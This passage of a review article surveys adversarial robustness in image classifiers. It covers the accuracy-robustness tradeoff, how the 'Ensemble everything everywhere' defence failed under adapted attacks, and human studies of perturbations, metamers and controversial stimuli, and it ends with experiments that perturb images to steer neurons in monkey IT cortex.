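Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that accuracy levels off below 100% because some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Three members of the research team labelled each of the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had got wrong, and recorded whether their confidence was high or low. They then did the same for the original versions.

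They were right about 64% of the attacked images on average. If they had also been right about the other 7,371 test images, which the network classified correctly under attack, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. This is close to the level at which networks will stop improving, according to the formula.

The team also gave the attacked images to GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as calling a horse a different animal. The rest had no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.46%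 to 96.46%.

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and often blurred, so a coordinated change of eight brightness levels can plausibly redraw a faint outline. An attack on a standard network doesn't need to do this, because changing the fine texture is enough. Against a robust network, changing the visible object may be one of the few changes that still work.

The test supports the claim that some of the benchmark's labels become wrong, but 90% is not a measured limit of human vision. The only three participants all came from the team that had proposed the explanation. They did only about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must have misnamed some of the originals too. By a rough calculation, three or four of the ten points they lost come from pictures that were hard before the attack. The attack also targeted the network rather than the participants. An attack on a better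 network would produce different images, on which people might score higher or lower, so the match between the two figures near 90% could be partly a coincidence.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had described the underlying problem in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to handwritten digits that led people to read a different digit, while robust networks kept the old label. Some of these networks came with a valid mathematical proof that no change of that size could alter their answer, which guaranteed that they would mislabel the changed digits.

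A norm measures only the size of a change, so a scatter of grey specks can have the same norm as a short stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. If the size limit is high enough to allow such strokes, a network that never changes its answer within the limit will sometimes be wrong. A limit low enough to exclude them also excludes many larger changes that people ignore. A perfect score on the usual benchmark is therefore not quite the right goal for a network that is supposed to see as people do. Reznik and colleagues argue for testing robustness and agreement with people separately.

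### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered photographs than standard networks do. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best standard network reaches 99.5%. For ImageNet, the figures are 77.94% and 91.0%.

Some of this gap arises because the best standard networks have better designs. When Bunzel compared each robust network with a standard one of the same or a similar design, the average gap fell from 12.0 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. The three transformers in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) allow a closer comparison. They reached 80% to 83% on ImageNet after ordinary training, but the RobustBench tables list their adversarially trained versions at only 72% to 74%.

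Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some kinds of data no classifier can be both highly accurate on unaltered inputs and robust to adversarial changes. In the data they analysed, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of measurement. One strong measurement equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The many weak measurements are each mostly noise and only slightly correlated with the label.

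Suppose there are 10,000 weak measurements, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their combined average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every measurement by up to 0.06 can shift the average of each weak one from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The strong measurement falls from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign doesn't change.

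If the strong measurement is right with probability p, and a classifier's error rate on ordinary examples is e, then its robust accuracy is at most

e × p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The reason is that the attack produces examples the classifier can't distinguish from ordinary disagreements between the strong measurement and the weak ones. Without an attack, a disagreement nearly always means that the strong measurement is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all examples can therefore follow the strong measurement in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the strong measurement is still right 95% of the time, but the weak ones now contradict it. The classifier still follows the strong measurement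 at most a fifth of the time, so it gets at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% right. If its ordinary error rate is 2%, the limit rises to 38%. A classifier that ignores the weak measurements altogether scores 95% with or without the attack.

The theorem would apply to a person sorting the same data, so its relevance to vision depends on whether photographs resemble the theorem's data model. At the perturbation sizes usually tested, they probably don't. An attacker can make the model's two classes overlap almost completely, but clear photographs of different objects are usually too far apart for that. The model may still describe a network trained on limited data, which hasn't learned robust features reliable enough to replace the fragile ones.

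Later results fit this reading. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on different mixtures of real and generated CIFAR-10 images. With real images alone, its clean accuracy was 77.16% and its robust accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.85%. When 90% of the images were generated, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. The extra images raised both by about 17 points, so accuracy and robustness don't add up to a fixed total.

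Wu and colleagues also used TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that minimises the ordinary loss plus β times a penalty for how much an attack changes the network's output. A larger β should increase robustness at the expense of accuracy. In their tests, however, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered both clean accuracy, from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

Combining networks can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. MixedNUTS, a system in the RobustBench tables, mixes the outputs of a standard and a robust classifier. On CIFAR-100, it has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network in the tables. Still, the best robust networks remain several points behind the best standard ones in clean accuracy, so later work has reduced the conflict between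 accuracy and robustness without removing it.

### Why so many defences failed

Because adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy, researchers keep looking for alternatives. Most of these have failed under closer testing, often because the defence hid the network's errors from the attack without removing them, a problem called gradient masking. The rounding that Croce and Hein found is one form of it, and a defence can also make the gradient change abruptly or vary at random. Someone who adapts the attack to the defence can still find the errors.

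Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed one of the more promising alternatives in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Their network received several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts, an idea they took from the eye's constant small movements. They also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the activity in its earlier layers may still indicate "dog". So they attached a readout to each of several layers and combined the answers with a rule that stops any single layer from dominating.

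They reported that, without any adversarial training, their network reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%, higher than any network had scored before. When they altered an image to make the network classify it as a chosen class, the changes often looked like that class to a person. They hypothesised that a network with this property will also be robust.

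In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the network with the published code and attacked it at the same budget of 8/255.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The random noise and the rule for combining layers had both masked the gradient. Zhang and colleagues got around this with existing techniques, averaging over the randomness and running the search on a version of the network with a simpler combining rule. They also checked the original evaluation by planting errors close to the test images, where an adequate attack should find them. The evaluation's attack found them only 60% of the time.

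AutoAttack is thus a good test for only some networks, so Croce and colleagues keep networks like this one out of RobustBench. They accept only defences that generally have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation while classifying.

The perturbations that fooled this network looked meaningful to people, but the network had very little robustness. Many robust networks do produce such perturbations, but a network that produces them isn't necessarily robust. This also weakens the argument that such a network has learned to see more as people do and will therefore be hard to fool.

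Zhang and colleagues also had to correct their own work, after Fort found a bug in their first version that had produced perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. Their corrected figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error. They could not test the adversarially trained version because its code and weights were not public, so the 78% remains unconfirmed.

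### Robustness to other kinds of change

Adversarial training protects a network against the kind of perturbation it was trained on, and some of that protection extends to other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained their large ImageNet network only on ℓ∞ attacks, yet it also has a robust accuracy of 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, its robust accuracy is 46.7% at a budget of 75. Both are records by a wide margin for networks trained this way. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that changes to a network's design and training that helped against ℓ∞ attacks helped even more against kinds of attack not used in training.

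These other budgets are small in total. The training attack may change every value of a large photograph by 4/255, which gives an ℓ2 change of 6.1 and an ℓ1 change of about 2,360. The other budgets are hard to defend against because the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. An ℓ1 budget of 75 can turn 25 pixels from black to white, which ℓ∞ training never involves.

A harsher test scores a network by its worst result across many attacks. *MultiRobustBench*, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, covers 16 networks, nine types of attack and 20 strengths of each. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the networks' worst-case robustness was below random guessing. A network can score this low by failing against just one type of attack, so the result shows that none of the networks was robust in general, not that they failed against every attack.

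Robust networks can do worse than standard ones when there is no attacker. Croce and colleagues compared four networks on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. One explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse, smooth patterns, which fog disturbs. Averaged over many kinds of damage, including noise and blur, adversarial training helps on CIFAR-10. On the corresponding ImageNet test, however, one robust network scores 36.09%, slightly below the 39.48% of a standard ResNet-50.

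## Do robust networks see images as people do?

Robust accuracy doesn't measure whether a network relies on the same parts of a picture as a person does. The appearance of the perturbations first suggested that adversarial training might bring networks closer to people in this respect. A perturbation that fools a standard network usually looks like faint static. In two papers from 2019, Engstrom, Santurkar and their colleagues reported that larger perturbations made for a robust network tend to add visible features of the new class. In one of the papers, *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, they used this effect to generate pictures and fill in missing regions with only a classifier. But they mostly judged the results by eye, so controlled experiments on people were still needed to confirm the impression.

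### Perturbations that change people's answers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran such an experiment with photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They computed perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three robust, with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, one perturbation pushed the network's answer away from the correct category, and eight others each pushed it towards a different one of the remaining categories.

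The 119 participants took part online. A picture appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200 and then nine buttons. There was no mask, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. The researchers also corrected for inattention. They mixed in pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which nobody paying attention should get wrong, and used mistakes on these to estimate the share of trials γ on which a person guessed. If the person chose a category on a share p̂ of trials, the corrected share was

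p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ).

The correction made little difference, because the average lapse rate was only 4.9%.

Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on ℓ2 budgets up to 30 because random noise within that limit hardly affects people. Such noise raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the study. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 30 is enough to change every color value by about 20 brightness levels. Two photographs from the collection typically differ by an ℓ2 distance of about 132.

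The network with a training budget of 3 produced the most effective perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category, close to the 89% error rate expected from guessing among nine categories. Unreadable pictures cannot fully explain these errors, because targeted perturbations led people to choose the category the researchers had selected in advance about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size made with the standard network had almost no effect on people's accuracy and did not steer them towards the target.

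Brief viewing doesn't explain the result. In a follow-up at a budget of 20, the perturbations disrupted people's answers about as often at 800 milliseconds as at 200. The effect also didn't depend on the collection of photographs. People chose the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same nine categories but came from another source, and 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. When the starting pictures were pure noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although many of the resulting images didn't look convincing. The researchers could also steer people towards animals outside the nine categories, such as koalas and octopuses, by matching the average representation of 60 photographs of the animal, but this worked less well on average.

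Gaziv and colleagues compared people's sensitivity with that of a second robust network, which had the same design and training budget as the first but different random starting weights. They used a second network because the perturbations had been computed on the first, not on the participants. People needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as often as the second network. In the same comparison with standard networks, tiny perturbations disrupted the second network, while even large ones hardly affected people. The factor of two may overstate the remaining difference in sensitivity, because the two robust networks were nearly identical in design, which helps perturbations transfer.

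### Was there room to draw a new object?

An attacker with a budget of 30 can draw shapes on an image, even though that budget is small compared with the distance between two photographs. The attacker could turn 300 pixels from black to white, enough for a thin circle 95 pixels across. At a quarter of full contrast, the attacker could mark about 4,800 pixels, nearly a tenth of the picture. If the attacker draws a cat over a dog, a person who answers "cat" has not made a mistake.

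Gaziv and colleagues included a control that bears on this objection. They blended each starting picture with a random photograph of the target category until the change reached the same budget, and people almost never chose the target. By their measure, blending needed a budget of 47 to make people choose the target more than 10% of the time, while changes made using the best robust network needed 9.

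The control shows that a change of 30 is too small for some methods of inserting an object, but it doesn't rule out that the network drew one. Two photographs are typically 132 apart, so a change of 30 takes the blend only about 23% of the way from one to the other, which leaves a dog with a faint cat over it. Much of the change goes into the background, where it does nothing to suggest a cat. An artist limited to the same amount of change would concentrate it on the ears, eyes and muzzle, and might do as well as the network. Comparing the network with an artist would be a stricter test.

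The objection seriously weakens the case that people have adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the original label may no longer be right. But it only slightly weakens the case that robust networks have become more like people. To produce a recognisable cat with so small a change, a network's gradient has to pick out parts of the image that people also use. The standard network's gradient did not, even though the researchers used the same algorithm and budget.

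The 60% success rate also means that many attempts failed. Gaziv and colleagues call a short route from one perceived category to another a "wormhole", and they leave open whether every image has a wormhole to every category. They also don't claim that human robustness comes from anything like adversarial training.

### Images that a network represents alike

Perturbation experiments test whether people respond to the same changes as a network. To test whether people also ignore the same differences, researchers build a model metamer, an image that produces nearly the same activity in some layer of the network as a photograph does. They use the method that Ilyas and colleagues used to rebuild training images, but usually start the search from random pixels. If people can't recognise the metamer, the network has discarded information that people need for recognition.

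Early tests of robust networks looked very promising. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues started from random pixels and searched for images that matched 100 photographs at the last layer before the readout. They then asked people whether each finished image looked more like the photograph or the random pixels. People chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a robust ResNet-50, but only 5.3% of the time for a standard one. Choosing between a photograph and static is easy, but people were also right 97% of the time for the robust network when they had to match each image to one of three similar photographs.

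Even so, the images look clearly different from the originals when viewed directly. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, tested whether the two look more alike in peripheral vision, which seems to keep a summary of local texture rather than the exact arrangement of its parts. In one task, twelve people kept their eyes on a central point while three pictures appeared to the side for 100 milliseconds each, then picked the odd one out. Images made with a robust network became harder to distinguish from the originals the further they were from the centre of gaze, until people were close to guessing. Images made with a standard network stayed easy to distinguish at every distance. Images made with a model of peripheral vision followed much the same pattern as the robust network's.

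Adversarially trained networks also resemble human vision, more modestly, in how they represent video. As a scene changes, its representation traces a path, and earlier research found that this path is straighter in human perception than in the raw pixels. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured straightness in networks by the average angle between successive steps of the path. Adversarial training made the path straighter in both convolutional and transformer classifiers, in most cases straighter than in the pixels. Training for robustness to blur, noise and similar damage did not have this effect. But two systems could both have straight paths and still group images into categories very differently.

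### How recognisable metamers are

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with 400 photographs from 16 categories and made metamers at several layers of each network. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the network's activity for the two images matched better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of images. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. To pass, a metamer only had to let people recognise the same kind of object as in its photograph, even if the two images didn't look identical.

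Feather and colleagues tested ten standard networks. People recognised metamers from the early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs, but their accuracy fell from layer to layer until it was near chance. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise, although the networks still gave them the original labels. Networks trained without labels produced similar results, and so did networks trained on restyled pictures to make them rely less on texture. The mismatch therefore doesn't come only from training on labels or from a preference for texture.

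Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made the metamers more recognisable to people, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. To test whether the benefit came only from smoother images, they forced a standard network's metamers to be smooth. This helped people somewhat, but less than adversarial training did. Still, people recognised late-layer metamers from robust networks less often than ordinary photographs, even with only 16 answers to choose from.

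More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of that came from the difference between robust networks as a group and all the others. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Nanda and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same attack. The networks had similar robust accuracies (50.9% and 48.4%), but people judged the first network's images to be closer to the photograph than to the starting noise 96% of the time, compared with 39% for the second's.

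These results are less puzzling given that adversarial training penalises a network for responding to changes that people ignore, but doesn't directly penalise it for failing to respond to changes that people notice. A robust network must assign the same label to every image very close to a photograph of a dog, but it can also assign that label to images that look nothing like a dog.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for large changes to an image that do not change a network's answer. The search kept the image at least a chosen ℓ2 distance from the original while raising the network's confidence in the original label. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 16, the attacked network still gave every image its original label, while a separately trained network classified only 48.5% of them correctly. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. The size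 of the gap between networks and human viewers is uncertain, because Borji used the separate network as a stand-in for people and included only five people in a pilot test.

### Quirks of one network

Feather and colleagues tested whether metamers reflect something that all deep networks ignore or something peculiar to each one by showing each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to other networks as well as to people, while other networks recognised metamers from robust networks more easily. Across 219 layers from different networks, the metamers that other networks recognised best were generally the ones that people recognised best. Much of what a standard network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

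People might have similar peculiarities, like the hidden weaknesses Kriegeskorte suspected, but nobody can test this by building metamers for a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition systems don't have to have these peculiarities, since changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks. That is good evidence for their claim, but it doesn't show that the human brain avoids them.

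The choice of search also affects the result. Nanda and colleagues added a term to their search that favoured images looking as different as possible from the photograph while still producing nearly the same representation. Without this term, 51% of a robust ResNet-50's images were closer to the photograph than to the starting noise, according to a computer measure of visual similarity. With it, the share fell to 14%, and for a smaller robust network it fell from 42% to 0.3%. The exact figures are weak evidence, because people did not judge these images and the search had optimised the same kind of measure that produced the scores. But the results suggest that the 99.5% agreement applies to the images an ordinary search finds, and that far worse mismatches exist.

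### Making networks disagree

If two networks confidently give different labels to the same image, at least one of them must disagree with people. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, built a test on this observation. They called an image controversial if network A confidently detects one class and network B another. For classes a and b, they scored an image x by the smallest of four numbers:

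min{ p_A(a|x), 1 − p_A(b|x), p_B(b|x), 1 − p_B(a|x) }.

Here p_A(a|x) is the probability A assigns to class a being in image x. The score is high only if A detects a and not b while B detects b and not a. The researchers started from random pixels and changed the image to raise this score. They did not have to assume what the right answer was, whereas ordinary attacks rely on the assumption that a small change doesn't change the correct label.

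The researchers compared nine digit classifiers and seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of 820 images. Sixty people, in two groups of 30, did the same for object categories, with each group rating 480 images. Most of the images were controversial, and the rest were ordinary test images. People didn't have to choose one label, so they could give a meaningless image a low rating for every label. The researchers then measured how well each network's probabilities correlated with people's ratings.

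On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the standard networks did. The best predictor was a hybrid classifier, trained both to label images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid did not differ significantly from the robust networks. On digits, a network with ℓ2 adversarial training came fourth, while one with ℓ∞ adversarial training was in the lowest group. No classifier reached the noise ceiling, the best score possible given how much people differ from one another. Golan and colleagues concluded that a network can resist large perturbations and still classify images in ways that clearly differ from people's.

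However, when both networks in a pair were robust, this method often produced images that people couldn't recognise at all. These images reveal a difference, but they are a questionable test of where a network draws the line between kinds of object, because most classifiers learn to tell objects such as dogs and trucks apart and aren't taught to tell objects from meaningless patterns.

### Clear pictures, opposite answers

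Reznik and colleagues avoided unrecognisable images by using an image generator trained on ImageNet. They searched over the generator's 130 inputs instead of changing pixels directly. These inputs controlled the picture's content and how it mixed two classes. An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards those on which the two networks disagreed most strongly. The algorithm needed no gradients, so gradient masking couldn't distort the search.

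The researchers used four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each of the six pairs of networks, they made three images for every ordered pair drawn from eight classes, which included lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship, giving 1,008 images in total. Ten people judged each image, choosing between the two networks' labels and reporting whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

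People mostly agreed with one another. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, a lower bound on the noise ceiling. But each network's answers matched people's on only 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The networks did no better on images that all ten people classified the same way.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks behind each image gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with whichever label a person picked. The average across all four networks therefore had to be about 50%, however much they resembled people. The experiment could still show whether one network matched people better than the others, and none did. In a simulation where a network's preferences determined the simulated people's choices, that network agreed with them on 85.5% to 87.9% of trials. The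 participants' strong agreement with one another is also informative, because it means that one of the two networks usually contradicted a clear human majority. If the networks had differed only about ambiguous pictures, the participants would have been divided too.

Searching for disagreements finds each network's worst cases, so it doesn't show how often the network disagrees with people on less adversarial images. Reznik and colleagues addressed this with 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures.

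| Comparison on the same 1,008 images | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with another | 67.2% |

Two people agree on these images 31.3 percentage points more often than two random guessers would. A network and a person agree 17.3 points more often than random guessers would, which is 55% of the margin between two people. These networks therefore have a good deal in common with people but still clearly differ from a typical participant. Neither higher robust accuracy nor more parameters went with higher agreement.

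The 14-point gap may partly reflect how Reznik and colleagues chose the images. They searched for images on which robust networks disagree, and many of the 17 networks had designs similar to those used in the search, so they may have shared some of the same weaknesses. Nobody searched for images on which people disagree. If such images could be found, agreement between people would be lower on them too. The researchers also tested no standard networks, so their study gives no reason to doubt the earlier finding that robust networks match people better than standard ones do.

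### Agreement near photographs, disagreement elsewhere

Perturbations designed using robust networks can change people's answers, even though these networks can still classify clear pictures differently than people do. These findings are compatible because a perturbation works on two systems if they respond to it in the same direction, even if they switch from one category to another at different points.

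Suppose an image contains an amount w of evidence for wings and an amount v of evidence for wheels. A person answers "plane" if w − v is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Network A uses 3w − v instead, and network B uses w − 3v.

| Image (w, v) | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a plane (4, 0) | 4, plane | 12, plane | 4, plane |
| Photograph of a truck (0, 4) | −4, truck | −4, truck | −12, truck |
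| Generated image (2, 1) | 1, plane | 5, plane | −1, truck |
| Generated image (1, 2) | −1, truck | 1, plane | −5, truck |

Both networks label the photographs correctly, and no perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1 can change their answers. The smallest perturbation that makes A call the truck a plane has a size of 1.26 and adds three units of wings for each unit of wheels it removes. A perturbation in the same proportions also changes the person's answer, but only at a size of 3.16, which is 2.5 times as large. However, the networks disagree on both generated images, and the person agrees with A on one and with B on the other.

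Adversarial training does little to prevent such disagreements, because it constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of the training images. The four networks that Reznik and colleagues attacked had a training budget of 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of at most 6.1, far smaller than the typical distance between two photographs. Adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance about where to put the boundary between categories in the large region between photographs of different classes. People agree about many images in that region, but networks with similar robust accuracy can divide it differently.

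The norm used in training may also explain some of the difference between the studies. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used ℓ2-trained networks and reported that ℓ∞-trained networks were much less effective at steering people. All four networks that Reznik and colleagues attacked were ℓ∞-trained. Robust ℓ2-trained networks might therefore agree with people more often on controversial images, but Reznik and colleagues didn't test any.

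Training a network on what images of each class look like, as well as on how to tell the classes apart, can give it guidance further from photographs. This may be why the hybrid classifier matched people best in Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. On ordinary test images, however, a standard network predicted people's ratings better than the hybrid did. Reznik and colleagues note that it remains to be tested whether such training would bring category boundaries closer to people's on images as varied as those in ImageNet.

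## Is the primate visual system itself vulnerable?

Experimenters can get closer to a white-box attack on a brain by fitting a network to recordings from its neurons and attacking that network. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this for a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*.

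### Six days of attacks on one monkey

The monkey had two implanted grids of 99 electrodes. Guo and colleagues used 21 recording sites, each of which picked up the combined firing of several neurons. To model them, they took a robust ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 training budget of 2 and added a layer that turned the activity of one of its late stages into 21 predicted responses. They then repeated the same procedure for six days:

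1. For each site, use PGD on the model to find one perturbation that raises the predicted response and one that lowers it, and keep whichever has the larger predicted effect.
2. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed images in random order for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes from each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appears.
3. Refit the whole model to these responses, including the responses to perturbed images.
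4. Start again the next day with new photographs.

On the first day the added layer had random weights, so the attack had little information to use. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1 grew by a factor of 2.7. Random noise and blending the photograph with one from another class each had much less effect. This may be why neuroscientists had not noticed that IT neurons are so sensitive to small changes.

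The researchers defined the normalised sensitivity of site i as

s̃ᵢ(ε) = (average over images of the largest |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / σᵢ.

Here rᵢ(x) is the site's response to image x, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its responses to many clean images. If σᵢ is 30 spikes per second and the attack shifts the site's firing rate by 60, the sensitivity is 2. Dividing by σᵢ allows a comparison with network units, whose activity has no natural scale. Neurons' responses also vary between presentations of the same image, which would inflate an average of absolute changes. The researchers therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the model had predicted and as negative otherwise.

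In a standard ResNet-50, attacks on units in the last layer before the readout shifted their responses by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive. But units in two robust networks, both trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The true gap between the IT sites and these robust units is probably larger, because the IT figure is only a lower bound, while the attacks on the network units were white-box and used 100 random starting points each.

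IT sites fire more for some kinds of object than for others, and the perturbations could also reverse these preferences. For 17 sites, the researchers took photographs from the category that each site responded to least and perturbed them to raise the response. The response exceeded the site's usual response to its preferred category at an average ℓ2 size of 4.0, and at only 2.5 for one site. At a size of 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The perturbed pictures usually didn't look like those categories.

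To test whether people could see such changes, the researchers showed 50 online participants two images for 100 milliseconds each, with a short gap between them, and asked whether the images were identical. With perturbations of size 1, participants were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were paying attention, since they scored 97.4% on pairs of obviously different photographs. The 51% figure doesn't apply to the larger perturbations that reversed the sites' preferences, which may have been easier to see.

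### Fragile neurons, stable perception?

Guo and colleagues called their result an apparent paradox, because primate vision seems robust while the neurons it depends on are far more sensitive than expected. They suggested two explanations. Recognition might not be robust after all, and a good enough attack would reveal this. Or the brain might correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that identifies the object.

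Lonnqvist and colleagues replied that there is a paradox only if IT represents each category with the activity of just a few neurons. They assumed that the monkey still recognised the objects. If it did, the experiment shows that IT doesn't represent categories this way, and a site can change its preferred category without the animal making a mistake. This is a good answer to the paradox, but nobody tested the assumption. The monkey only had to look at a point on the screen, so the experiment couldn't show whether the animal still recognised the objects.

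Pooling the activity of many neurons doesn't guarantee robustness either. Suppose a readout averages the responses of 100 sites and labels an image "dog" if the average is positive. A photograph of a dog produces a response of 0.5 at every site, and a perturbation within the budget can shift the response at any one site by 2.

| Attack | Effect on the sites | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at one site | One falls by 2 | 0.48 (dog) |
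| Aimed at the average, every site has its own unrelated direction | All fall by 0.2 | 0.3 (dog) |
| Aimed at the average, all sites share one direction | All fall by 2 | −1.5 (truck) |

In the second row, the attacker has to divide the budget among 100 perpendicular directions, so each site moves by only 2/√100. In the third row, a single pattern works on every site, so pooling gives no protection. Guo and colleagues' single-site measurements are consistent with both cases. The monkey's robustness therefore depends on how much the sites' most harmful directions overlap and on how later areas weight the sites.

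A test of the whole system would have to aim the perturbations at the monkey's choice, using a model fitted to both its answers and its neural responses. The monkey would name or match the object while the electrodes recorded, and the researchers would refit the model to its mistakes, as they did with the recording sites. Guo and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind. It would also need a control network attacked through a fitted copy, with the same number of trials, because a white-box attack would again give the attacker more access to the network than to the monkey.

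The perturbations must also stay small. According to Guo and colleagues, an earlier attempt to change monkeys' neural responses and their answers in a two-way task used clearly visible perturbations, with ℓ2 sizes between 21.4 and 43. Above about 20, an attacker can succeed without any model by pasting in part of another object.

The closest available evidence comes from people. Perturbations designed with robust networks began to steer people's answers at an ℓ2 size of about 9, whereas an average size of 4.0 reversed the preferences of the monkey's sites. One would expect this difference if pooling gives some protection. But nobody had fitted the first set of perturbations to the people who saw them, and the two experiments measured different things in different species.

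### Steering several sites at once

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) moved from single sites to small groups of sites. They wanted to push a group's activity in a direction chosen in advance without otherwise changing it. In the simplest case, this means raising one site's response without changing its neighbours' responses.

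The researchers ran six two-day experiments in three monkeys. On the first day of each, they recorded the responses of about ten IT sites to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to those responses and used it to design perturbations for new photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey the clean and perturbed versions.

They measured responses in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to ordinary photographs, so a span of 4σ covers nearly all of a site's usual range. In one group of seven sites, targeting three sites one at a time raised the targeted site's response by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ respectively, while the other sites changed little. The first site normally fired 54 to 294 spikes per second, but it averaged 514 in response to the perturbed images.

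The researchers also tried to raise activity at several sites together in set proportions. Activity shifted by an average of 2.7σ in the intended direction, about 2.6 times the size of the side effects. The side effects differed in direction between photographs, so averaging over images partly cancelled them and raised the ratio to 4.9. In another test, the researchers used sequences of crops from ordinary phone photographs, timed to imitate a monkey's eye movements. They applied 11 sets of perturbations, each aimed at a different pattern of activity across six sites, and the resulting activity chart legibly spelled "MIT".

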